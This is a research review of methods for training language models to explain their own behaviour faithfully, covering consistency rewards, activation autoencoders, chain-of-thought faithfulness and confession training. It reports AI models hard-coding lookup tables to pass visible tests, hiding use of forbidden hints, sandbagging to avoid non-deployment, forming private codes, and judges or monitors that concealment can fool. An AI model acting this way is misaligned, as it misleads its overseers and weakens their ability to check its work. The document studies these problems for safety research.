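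In earlier attempts, the models often settled on a principle such as "be safe" for every kind of request. Almost any behaviour fits that principle under some reading. Pres and colleagues dealt with this by asking for specific criteria, using the jury and, when training behaviour, adding a reward that discouraged unnecessary refusals. These measures worked less well with Qwen3-8B. It complied with nearly every request in the training set, so a vague rule scored as well as a precise one, and the explanations became only slightly more useful for prediction.

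### When a change in behaviour is welcome

Some statements about behaviour are meant to guide it. If a developer publishes a rule against helping with discrimination and the model breaks it, the right fix is to change the model. In one example from Pres and colleagues, the original model offered to screen university applicants from minority backgrounds for "cultural fit", but it refused after behaviour training.

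This works as alignment training because people want the rule for reasons other than the consistency score. A high score isn't itself a reason to want a rule. Pres and colleagues note that a model which refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb" would be easy to predict but would have a poor policy. Behaviour training rewards responses for matching whatever rule the model states, so a developer should check the rule before using it as a target.

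A change in behaviour is gaming if training produces it because the new behaviour is easier to describe, and the developer then reports the higher score as better self-explanation. This can happen even if the new behaviour is harmless. A useful test is whether the developer would want the change even if explanations earned no reward. By that test, the fall in HarmBench failures is an improvement in safety, but it is not evidence that the model describes itself better.

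A model can make an explanation true by changing its behaviour only if the explanation covers future behaviour. It can make "I refuse such requests" true by refusing them from now on, but "I chose B because of the professor" describes a decision it has already made. If researchers test the claim about the professor by rerunning the updated model without that hint, they may credit the model for a dependence on the hint that developed only after it gave the explanation.

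### Explanations that keep up with changing behaviour

Training can also accidentally make explanations stop matching behaviour. A common method is to record how a model behaves, turn the records into correct explanations, and train the model to give them. If its behaviour changes during training, the explanations go out of date. The influence labels that Cheah and colleagues computed before training have this problem.

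Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that out-of-date labels can still teach a model to explain its current behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, then asked whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. The training labels came from the original model and stayed fixed. Training also penalised the model for changing its answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and current models' answer probabilities.

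The model's answers changed slightly anyway. On held-out questions, the trained model's explanations matched its own new behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases. This figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call the effect introspective coupling.

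They also checked whether the model had become easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on explanations of the new model, and the copy matched the new model's behaviour only 78.5% of the time. The new behaviour was therefore no easier for another model to learn, and the new model explained its own behaviour more accurately than the copy did.

The model could even explain behaviour that had no explanation labels. In one experiment, it also learned answers to invented questions about nonsense science, without explanations. It then correctly explained its behaviour on those questions 90.5% of the time, and on new nonsense questions 79.8% of the time.

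The coupling seems to depend on computation that the answer and the explanation share. To test this, Guo and colleagues copied internal activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on both outputs. The effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89 across positions in the network. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty on changing answers, and 0.20 in the original model.

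Without the penalty, the coupling disappeared, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues suspected that this happens when the training labels are too often wrong about the model's current behaviour. To test this, they generated new labels at every training step and controlled the share that were correct. With at least 70% correct, the explanations tracked the current behaviour. At 60% or less, they matched neither the current behaviour nor the original. The answers drifted from the original by about the same amount at every setting, so the accuracy of the labels explains the difference better than closeness to the original model does.

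The figure of 0.7 comes from one model on one task and is not a general constant. The learning rate was five times the usual one, because at the usual rate even very noisy labels did little damage. In another experiment at the usual rate, Guo and colleagues took all the explanation labels from a Llama model, which agreed with the original Qwen's labels only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still tracked its own behaviour best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Higher learning rates also strengthened the coupling while making the behaviour drift further, which is the opposite of what the agreement hypothesis predicts.

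### Fixing the answers before the explanations

The usual remedy is to sample the answer first and apply the reward only to the explanation tokens, as Cheah et al. and Damani et al. did.

The theory supports this design. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each update treats the outcome as fixed, training can settle only on accurate reports. In the earlier example, suppose the forecaster starts by reporting 0. The event's probability is then 0.2, so the next report is 0.2. That raises the probability to 0.3, and the following reports are 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. The forecaster never gains by choosing a report for its effect on the event. The reports converge in this example because each change in the report moves the probability by only half as much.

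The model must answer before it writes its explanation. If it writes the explanation first and then reads it while answering, an ordinary policy gradient credits the explanation for any answer that made it look accurate. This brings back the forecaster's incentive to report 0. A chain of thought always has this problem because it comes before the answer. In Counterfactual Simulation Training, some of the gains came from more predictable answers. Removing the reward from the answer tokens doesn't help, since the reasoning text can still steer the answer.

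Even when the model answers before it explains, both outputs depend on the same weights, so training on the explanation can change the answer. When Guo and colleagues trained only on explanations, with no penalty for changing answers, the model kept both its original answers (with and without the hint) on about 54% of questions. With the penalty, it kept both on about 86%. Most of the change without the penalty was in the answers given with the hint, which are the ones the explanations were about. This was supervised training on all the model's weights, so reinforcement learning might cause less drift, but restricting training to the explanation tokens doesn't keep the model's behaviour from changing.

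Stable accuracy is weak evidence that a model's answers have stayed the same, because the model can get different questions right while its total stays constant. Damani and colleagues reported steady accuracy, which doesn't show how many individual answers changed. A developer needs to check whether the answer to each question changed, both with and without the hint, because the hint's influence depends on both answers.

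This drift is less worrying than deliberate simplification because the explanation gradient doesn't favour answers that are easy to describe, although selection outside the gradient can. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a search over training settings will favour whatever raises the final score, including changes in the outcome. Pres and colleagues did a mild form of this when they chose the checkpoints with the highest consistency on validation data. There is little sign that this simplified the explanation-trained model, since Gemini's accuracy without the rule was 73.2%, compared with 73.0% before training. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on past data might still choose predictions for their effects if it searches for high-scoring ones, or if it generalises that way once it can influence outcomes.

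Hudson's remedy has several predictors compete, scoring each by how far it beats the others' average. If an outcome becomes easier to predict, everyone's score rises and the margin stays the same. GRPO has a similar effect when it scores a group of explanations against a single answer, because it subtracts the group's average reward. However, Hudson's proof assumes all the predictors have access to the true probabilities. If a self-explaining model competed against an outsider with less information about it, the incentive to behave unpredictably would return.

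The only way to completely prevent the reward from changing the answers is to freeze the answering weights and train a separate copy, or a removable set of added weights, to write the explanations. The drawback is that the explainer may fall behind when the developer later updates the answering model, since the coupling that Guo and colleagues found arose in models that used the same weights for both tasks. With small sets of added weights, they found no coupling even when the answers and explanations shared them. If the weights stay shared, it is better to penalise changes to the answers. In their tests on hinted questions, a penalty coefficient of just 0.005 was enough to make the explanations fit the model's current behaviour better than its old behaviour.

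## Can explanations be rewarded for matching the model's internal state?

The rewards discussed so far compare an explanation with the model's answers. But different mechanisms can produce the same answers, as with the earlier loan classifier that uses postcodes but appears to use income. A developer who has the model's weights can also examine the computation. At every layer and every position in the text, a language model computes an activation, a list of often several thousand numbers that later layers use as input. Researchers have used access to the model's internals to train models on the findings of interpretability methods, to score descriptions of activations, and to make answers depend more on the written reasoning.

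### Training on the findings of interpretability methods

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on three kinds of label. The first described a feature, a direction in the activations that responds to one type of input, such as city names. The second came from activation patching. They ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed and what it changed to. For the third, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded how the answer changed when they removed the hint.

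The table shows how often an explainer's prediction about Qwen3-8B exactly matched the label. To match, the prediction had to be right about both whether the output changed and what the new output was.

| Explainer | Patching | Hint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Qwen's lead over Llama suggests that Qwen used some knowledge of its own internals, though another model could evidently learn much of the task too. Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model and left the original fixed, so the original's behaviour could not change to match the explanations.

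Fine-tuning a model on labels from an interpretability method minimises cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the label's text. The best policy is therefore to give each label the probability that the method would produce it. This rewards the model for honestly forecasting the method's output, but that output is true of the model only if the method is right.

Random errors in the labels do little harm. If a method gives the right description 70% of the time and spreads its errors over many wrong ones, the right description is still the most likely output. In a similar result from Li and colleagues, a simulator predicted a feature's activity slightly better from the trained Llama's descriptions than from the labels (correlations of about 0.45 and 0.43). But a reward for matching the labels would have penalized those improvements. Systematic errors do more harm. If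 the method always describes a sarcasm feature as "exclamation marks", a perfectly trained explainer will too.

Attribution methods produce a simpler kind of label by estimating how much each input word contributed to an answer. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, replaced each word w of an input x with a redaction marker and measured how far the probability of the model's answer ŷ fell:

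I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w redacted).

The word with the largest drop became the label. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classified as negative, the label might be "hate". They called these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has truly faithful explanations to train on.

After training, they redacted the word that the model named and checked whether its answer flipped. On a sentiment task, the share of flips rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Training on the task's correct answers instead barely changed these figures. On news topics, however, the smaller model's share fell from 24.8% to 19.9%. Training in one style of explanation also helped with others. For example, a model trained to name the important word became better at rewriting a sentence to reverse its own answer.

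Redacting the labelled word flipped the answer only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. If the only possible answers are positive and negative, no other single word could flip it more often, because if redacting any word flips the answer, redacting the one with the largest fall does too. So for about two thirds of the texts, redacting any one word would not have flipped the answer, but the model still had to name one.

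The label and the test also both use redaction markers. A marker is an odd input and may itself disturb the model, apart from the effect of removing the original words. If so, the explainer learns where a marker disturbs the model most, and the test counts this as faithfulness. Testing with ordinary replacement words would help to distinguish the marker's effect from real faithfulness.

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared the input words that influenced an answer with those that influenced its explanation. They found that rank correlation measured the match between the two sets of word importances more reliably than cosine similarity. An earlier version of the paper, which describes the data of over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations, reports that the match was largely unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

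They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one text over another, and based the preferences on these attributions. The match improved without a loss of accuracy, and the improvement carried over to other domains. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not achieve comparable gains.

This reward elicits explanations that draw on the same parts of the input as the answer did, but it doesn't check what they claim about those parts. If the professor's hint decided the answer, "I followed the professor" and "I ignored the professor" would both depend heavily on the hint, so either could match the answer's attributions.

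### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural-language autoencoder needs no labels for individual explanations during reinforcement learning. In the design of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one network, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short English text. A second network, the reconstructor, reads only that text and produces an estimate ĥ. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the verbalizer's reward is

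−‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 cos(h, ĥ) − 2,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Both networks first learn from descriptions written by another language model. GRPO then trains the verbalizer, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's new texts. The explained model stays frozen. The verbalizer is a separate network, so the text isn't strictly a self-explanation, but it makes claims about the model's internal state.

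Developers already use these texts in audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the texts revealed cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether the reconstruction depends on what the texts say. The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. For each claim, a language model rewrote the text, replacing only that claim with a false one, and Dingeto measured how much the reconstruction worsened. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original texts scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.02 in only 4.2% of cases, by more than 0.05 in 2.1%, and by more than 0.10 in 1.6%.

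The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic only 28% of the time in a control where the activation was known to encode it. Still, most specific claims had almost no effect on the reward, so the reward provided little incentive to make them true.

### Passing the test by gist

On the released model, the score depended mostly on the general subject of the text. A paraphrase still scored 0.75, but hiding the content words reduced the score to 0.04. Much of the missing detail was probably not in the activation, because simple linear classifiers (probes) recovered specific facts from it only about a third as well as they recovered the gist. The verbalizer can fill in such details freely, since relying on them does not improve the reconstructor's output.

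In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text identified Jonn Hart as a stage name and gave the man's real name. The explanation conveyed that a real name was being given, but contained several invented ones.

Across four released autoencoders, they found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the explanations' claims. Yet a language model given only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When they retrained autoencoders for three models, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with reconstruction quality (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). An unsupported claim may still be true of the model, which may represent something the text never mentions, but it is hard to defend invented names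 this way.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a reader could use such explanations to tell true accounts from false ones. The test used about 95 real conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight fluent false versions that changed one or two of its claims. A judge tried to pick out the true account. Because wording alone can give away the true account, Denamganaï also measured a baseline by giving the judge evidence from the wrong conversation. The gain is the judge's improvement over this baseline when given the right evidence, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

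The judge gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the autoencoder's explanation, compared with 92% to 100% with the transcript. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an account came from, which is consistent with the idea that they carry the gist.

A reader can answer these questions from the transcript without an autoencoder, so a more useful test is a question the transcript can't answer, such as whether a hint caused an answer. Denamganaï tested this by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges learned little from them.

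Bazzani and Mossing tried a related test on Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. Over the first 100 training steps, the explanations became better at revealing whether the mark had caused a wrong answer, but further training and changes to the method didn't improve them any more. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe suggests instead that, at least in the two models it covered, the information is present but reconstruction rewards the verbalizer too little for reporting it.

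### Passing the test with a private code

The verbalizer and reconstructor can also agree on false wording, much as a simulator trained alongside a model could learn to treat "Well" as a confession. Dingeto tested for this in a setting where the truth was known exactly. Small models learned to continue stories built from a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The autoencoder read an activation from the middle of each story, after the first three slots and before the last two.

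In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror and went on to paint, and the reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing any one of "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by at least 0.10, so the reconstructor was relying on all three false words. Changing the true name, "Mia", barely changed it. The story hadn't yet mentioned Mia's activity when the autoencoder read the activation, so "paint" could not have reported it.

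Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto scored the same texts with a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. In the slots that carried codes, the share of claims the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The reconstruction still depended on true claims.

Denamganaï proves that reconstruction scores, like an ideal simulator's scores, don't change when the texts are consistently recoded. Rewarding reconstruction therefore produces texts that this particular reconstructor can use, and the two can adapt to each other. Starting from ordinary descriptions makes private codes less likely but doesn't rule them out. However, private codes don't explain the weak results on real conversations. For Qwen, a reconstructor from another autoencoder worked as well on the explanations as the original one. Gemma's original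 reconstructor had some advantage, but it still separated true accounts from false ones poorly.

### Changing the reward, or the model

Dingeto directly rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. Training with GRPO raised this reward, but an independent check of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

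Bazzani and Mossing used a language model judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Using this reward only for the last 50 training steps made the claims more accurate, but using it throughout training made the texts vague and full of hedges.

Lek and colleagues changed what the reconstruction measures. Squared error elicits only a mean, as in ordinary scoring-rule theory. If μ is the average of all the activations that are compatible with a text, the lowest expected error for a reconstruction of length 1 is

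2 − 2‖μ‖.

Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The text "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero. The error is 2 with or without the text, so the verbalizer gets no reward for this information.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, approximates the logarithmic rule. It rewards a text for making the actual activation more probable under a model of the whole distribution, so it gives credit for "horizontal". In Gemma-3-12B, 60.8% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 77.8% under squared error, and the explanations were about as useful. In the other two models, the share was 72% to 73%, compared with 81% to 84%, so most claims still lacked support in all three. A likelihood reward also fails to detect private codes, for the same reason that a reconstruction reward does.

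Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP, trains the explained model instead of the verbalizer. The developer first chooses which content should be readable, such as the place and object in a story. During training, simple linear predictors try to read that content from the activation, and their error is added to the usual language-modelling loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w · prediction error,

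where w sets the weight of the second term. In the story experiments, new verbalizers then described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. Dingeto chose 64 content words and trained the model to keep their presence readable. The words in the new verbalizer's texts were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. A separately trained probe was more reliable, ranking a true word above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

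Dingeto also simulated an adversary that replaced true words with the false ones that best preserved the reconstruction score. The adversary avoided about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would incur. The probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time, but without RECAP it did no better than chance.

RECAP can be gamed too. With 512 words, most of them rare, the predictors could get a low error by always answering "absent", so the words did not become readable. Weighting present and absent words equally fixed this, but keeping so many words readable noticeably worsened the model's ordinary predictions. The readability also faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors.

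Most importantly for explanations, RECAP checks what an activation stores, which may not be what the model uses. Replacing the chosen content in the activation barely changed the model's behaviour. A probe could therefore confirm that an activation stored the professor's hint even if the hint did not affect the model's answer.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Another way to use internal access is to push the model to answer through its written reasoning, so that a reader can see more of what produced the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three conditions for a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A:

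- C is sufficient if it largely determines A, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- C is complete if P adds almost nothing about A once C is known, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- C is necessary if changing it changes A.

They changed only how training updated the weights. The model still earned its reward for correct answers or passing tests, not for these properties. One method blocked the answer's direct access to the prompt during the update. Another, CoT Gradient, let only the reasoning positions contribute directly to the weight update.

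In the code-repair experiment, Gemma 3 models received a faulty program with some visible tests and earned a reward for passing them. They learned to cheat by writing a lookup table that returned the expected output for each one. The four-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all of the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, whether or not Jia and colleagues changed the updates.

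After ordinary training, the model's reasoning almost never showed the lookup table. After training with CoT Gradient and two of the other three methods, it often did, and the pattern was the same in a larger model. A language model judge found that the reasoning revealed the cheat almost every time with CoT Gradient. These methods made cheating easier to detect but did not prevent it.

The main measure counted a cheat as disclosed if lookup code appeared in the reasoning. In one published example, the reasoning mentions wrong dimensions and loop ranges, then presents the lookup table as the "corrected version". A reader who checks the code will find the cheat, but the model's description of it is false. The answer may depend on this text, in which case the text is causally faithful, but it isn't an honest explanation.

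An arithmetic experiment has a similar weakness. The prompts included a guess from a Stanford professor that was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more often but seldom mentioned them, while the changed updates made mentions much more common. However, any appearance of the professor's number in the reasoning counted as a mention, even if the model had copied the number and presented it as its own result.

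Jia and colleagues also ran a test on harder maths problems, using a separate measure of explicit acknowledgement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints, then added wrong ones at test time. The model followed the hints at similar rates after CoT Gradient and ordinary training. But explicit acknowledgement declined over the course of ordinary training and stayed stable with CoT Gradient. This is better evidence that CoT Gradient preserves some of the model's openness about influences absent from its training.

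Because these methods don't score the explanation, the model has no explanation reward to game. If a developer used the three conditions as a reward, the model could game it by writing only "The answer is B" as its reasoning and copying its answer from there. The reasoning determines the answer, so H(A | C) = 0, and I(P; A | C) is also zero because it can't exceed H(A | C). Changing B to D in the reasoning changes the answer, so the reasoning is also necessary. It therefore meets all three conditions without giving any reason for choosing B.

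The measurements would add further loopholes. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a DeepSeek model in 54.3%, but one measure of necessity, which compares the model's answer probabilities with and without the reasoning, ranked the DeepSeek model higher. A related measure of completeness became unreliable when the model was nearly certain of its answer, a state that reinforcement learning often produces. Gradient-based measures ranked the two models correctly, but they capture only how the answer responds to very small changes in the text, and a comparison of two models is little evidence of how reliable these measures would be as training rewards.

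## Can a judge reward honesty it cannot fully check?

In most training, a judge reads what the model wrote and scores it. Nobody examines the model's internals or reruns it without a hint. In ordinary preference training, the judge is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people would prefer. It can compare a response with the instructions, but it has no access to the process that produced the response. An explanation can therefore score well by describing a process that never took place.

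### One score for the answer and the explanation

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B two tasks with a forbidden clue in the prompt. In Math Book, the model had to solve an algebra problem, and the clue was the worked solution. In BiasQA, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker, and was told not to rely on stereotypes about professions. The model used the clues anyway. Its accuracy on Math Book was 18 percentage points higher with the solution in the prompt, but it acknowledged using the solution in only 1.6% of its responses.

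They also checked how a reward model would score such admissions. A larger Llama model wrote three responses to each maths problem: a wrong one, a correct one that admitted using the solution, and a correct one that didn't mention it. The admission lowered the score when the prompt forbade using the solution, but made no difference without that instruction. Marking down an admitted breach of instructions is reasonable, but a model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the breach.

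Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model with DPO, using the responses that the reward model ranked highest and lowest out of ten as the preferred and rejected texts. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct (or stereotyped) answer only when the clue was present, but the explanation didn't acknowledge the clue.

To fix this, they gave the reward model evidence of what had caused the answer, called a causal attribution. They had the model answer again without the clue. If the answer changed, they added a disclaimer to the original response before the reward model scored it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." A stricter version added the disclaimer only if the clue had led the model to the correct or stereotyped answer. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations after training with a reward model of 27 billion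 parameters and with one of 8 billion.

| Training | Math Book, 27B | Math Book, 8B | BiasQA, 27B | BiasQA, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 25.7% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Disclaimer for any change | 28.3% | 24.5% | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Stricter disclaimer | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 7.4% |

Ordinary preference training did clear harm in only one of the four cases, BiasQA with the larger reward model. When Ferreira and colleagues used the majority answer from 16 samples instead of a single response, the share on Math Book also rose, from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model. The disclaimers helped much more on BiasQA than on Math Book, probably in part because they relied on comparing single random samples, and a model's answer to a hard maths problem can change by chance. The BiasQA figures are rough, because the model that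 detected acknowledgements agreed with human labels only 79% of the time, compared with 95% on Math Book.

The disclaimer removes the reward for concealment, but it doesn't reward honesty. Ferreira and colleagues added it whether or not the explanation mentioned the clue, so a model that used the clue faced about the same penalty either way. The model's best response was to stop using the clue, which is what the developer wanted here. This reduces unfaithful explanations, but largely because the model uses the clue less. Still, models usually acknowledged the clue more often than after ordinary preference training.

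More generally, penalising a model for what its reasoning text reveals can teach it to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this conflict. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, the confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a coding test keeps its reward for passing and can earn more by admitting it cheated.

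An agent that needs an overseer's approval has a stake in its report beyond the score, and that stake undermines the scoring rule. The design removes this stake. It also trains only on the confession tokens, which come after the answer. The same weights still produce both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest reporter in added weights that are switched off while the model answers.

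The separation protects the model only if developers maintain it. If they used confessions to find cheating and then trained the model against it, admitting a fault would again lead to a penalty.

OpenAI's judge has no labels showing whether the model really broke an instruction. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession of a fault, and b the probability that it accepts a false denial. If an accepted report earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, honesty pays when

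a > b.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming task on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating is then the better policy for the main answer. If a false denial also fools the confession judge half the time, an honest confession still earns more reward on average, provided the judge accepts more than half of honest admissions. This seems achievable because the model can point to the code that cheats, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching the whole answer for faults.

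The judge can therefore make many mistakes without dishonesty earning more reward than honesty. However, the inequality must hold for each kind of fault. The judge must also reject false admissions, or a model that did nothing wrong could earn more reward by inventing a fault.

A model may also be unsure whether it broke an instruction. Let p be the probability it assigns to having done so, d the probability that the judge accepts a true claim of compliance, and f the probability that it accepts a false admission. Admitting a fault earns pa + (1 − p)f on average, and denying it earns pb + (1 − p)d. Admission therefore pays when

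p(a − b) > (1 − p)(d − f).

With a = d = 0.9, b = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the model should admit a fault only if it is more than two-thirds sure of it. A judge that is easier to fool with denials raises this threshold. The list of uncertainties helps because the model can report a suspicion there without having to say yes or no.

### What the confession experiments found

OpenAI tested the inequality by using a deliberately weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", even when the sentence had a different length. As training continued, the judge detected fewer of these failures, but the confessions became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all of the failures. One confession stated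 that the model had labelled its sentences with the required counts but had not met them.

The result supports the argument for faults like these, where an admission shows the judge exactly what to check. But no comparison run used the same task training without the reward for confessions, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from that reward. A model that has learned a trick may become better at describing it even without that reward.

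Training a model to fool a judge in its answers could also make it less honest in its confessions. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (2026), Africa and Pfau found little spread of dishonesty from one task to others. They trained models on arguments the models had written about whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. Training on false conclusions had nearly the same effect on unrelated honesty tests as training on true ones. The effect elsewhere was weak even when they chose persuasive false arguments and a probe could usually recover the right answer from the model's activations. They didn't test confessions, and they suggest that longer tasks with repeated successful concealment might have a stronger effect.

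OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. If it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, 4.4% would mean that it didn't confess to 22% of its failures. According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't noticed.

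Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. A separate judge checked whether each confession named the particular misbehaviour and said that it had broken an instruction. Overall, training made such confessions much more common when the model had misbehaved, and had little effect on how often they appeared when it hadn't.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The prompt said developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. Fewer confessions met the standard after training than before. Most failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the threshold.

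This weakness matters for self-explanation because the judge can see the wrong answers but not the reason for them. Checking the reason would require rerunning the model without the deployment threshold. Without that evidence, the judge may reward a partial confession as much as a complete one.

When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor either the confession or the chain of thought, the confession was often less useful for detecting the influence of a hint or bias, though it sometimes helped. They note that the tests measured influence, while confessions concern wrongdoing. A model that follows the professor's hint may not have broken any instruction, so it may have nothing to confess. However, confessions still work when the model writes no chain of thought.

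### When silence pays

The acceptance inequality can fail when misconduct is subtle. Critics of confessions give the example of a model that tampers with a measurement. Suppose the judge would notice the tampering only 0.1% of the time, but the honest account is so complicated that the judge would misunderstand it and mark it inaccurate 5% of the time. Then a = 0.95 and b = 0.999, so the model does better by keeping quiet about the tampering and perhaps admitting a few trivial faults. With the penalty for drifting from the original model set at β = 0.02, as in the earlier example, the difference of 0.049 would multiply the odds of silence by about 12.

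In reply, the developers of confessions say that they are exploring judges with more computation than the model and a heavy penalty for omitting tampering. In this example, the penalty L must satisfy

0.999 − 0.001L < 0.95,

so it must be more than 49 times the reward for an accepted confession. It would also have to fall more often on models that conceal tampering than on honest ones. If the judge wrongly accused honest reporters 0.1% of the time, the penalty would lower both expected rewards equally and silence would still pay. Random audits could help by raising the chance of detection, and a panel of judges might misread fewer honest accounts.

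Another proposal is to add a bonus for the most serious fault that the model accurately confesses. With a bonus B, an honest account earns 0.95(1 + B) on average, so a bonus slightly above 0.05 raises the average above 1. But if the judge understood the account only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about 4. A model that had done nothing wrong could then gain by inventing a serious fault. If an honest report of compliance earned 0.9 on average, inventing a fault would earn more whenever the judge believed it more than 18% of the time.

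Developers could also plant subtle opportunities to cheat and reward the model for reporting the ones it takes. They could tell the judge where to look, so a would probably exceed b. But the model might still not report taking opportunities that nobody planted, especially if it can recognise the planted ones.

### Reporting what the judge would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a general form of this problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what a camera will show after each possible action. The AI may choose an action because it predicts the camera will still show the diamond, even though a thief will have taken the diamond and tampered with the camera. The developers want to train a reporter that uses the AI's internal knowledge to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

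Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people think they know the answer. It could become what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which translates the AI's knowledge into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the AI's actions. When people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. When people are fooled, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats their mistake.

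A confession can work like a human simulator. For each answer, the model can submit whichever report the judge is more likely to accept, which earns at least as much reward as always confessing honestly. Such a model admits blatant cheating and denies cheating that the judge would miss, so it looks honest in every case the judge can check. Similarly, when asked why it chose answer B, the model can give the subject-matter argument the judge would expect and be rewarded for plausibility.

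The developer could try to favour the direct translator by adding another term to the reward. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one such term, which rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the AI's internal state. A human simulator ignores hidden details in that state, so it should score badly. But a reporter could use the state as a source of randomness to choose between situations that fit the video. Its answers would then depend on the state without reporting what it represents.

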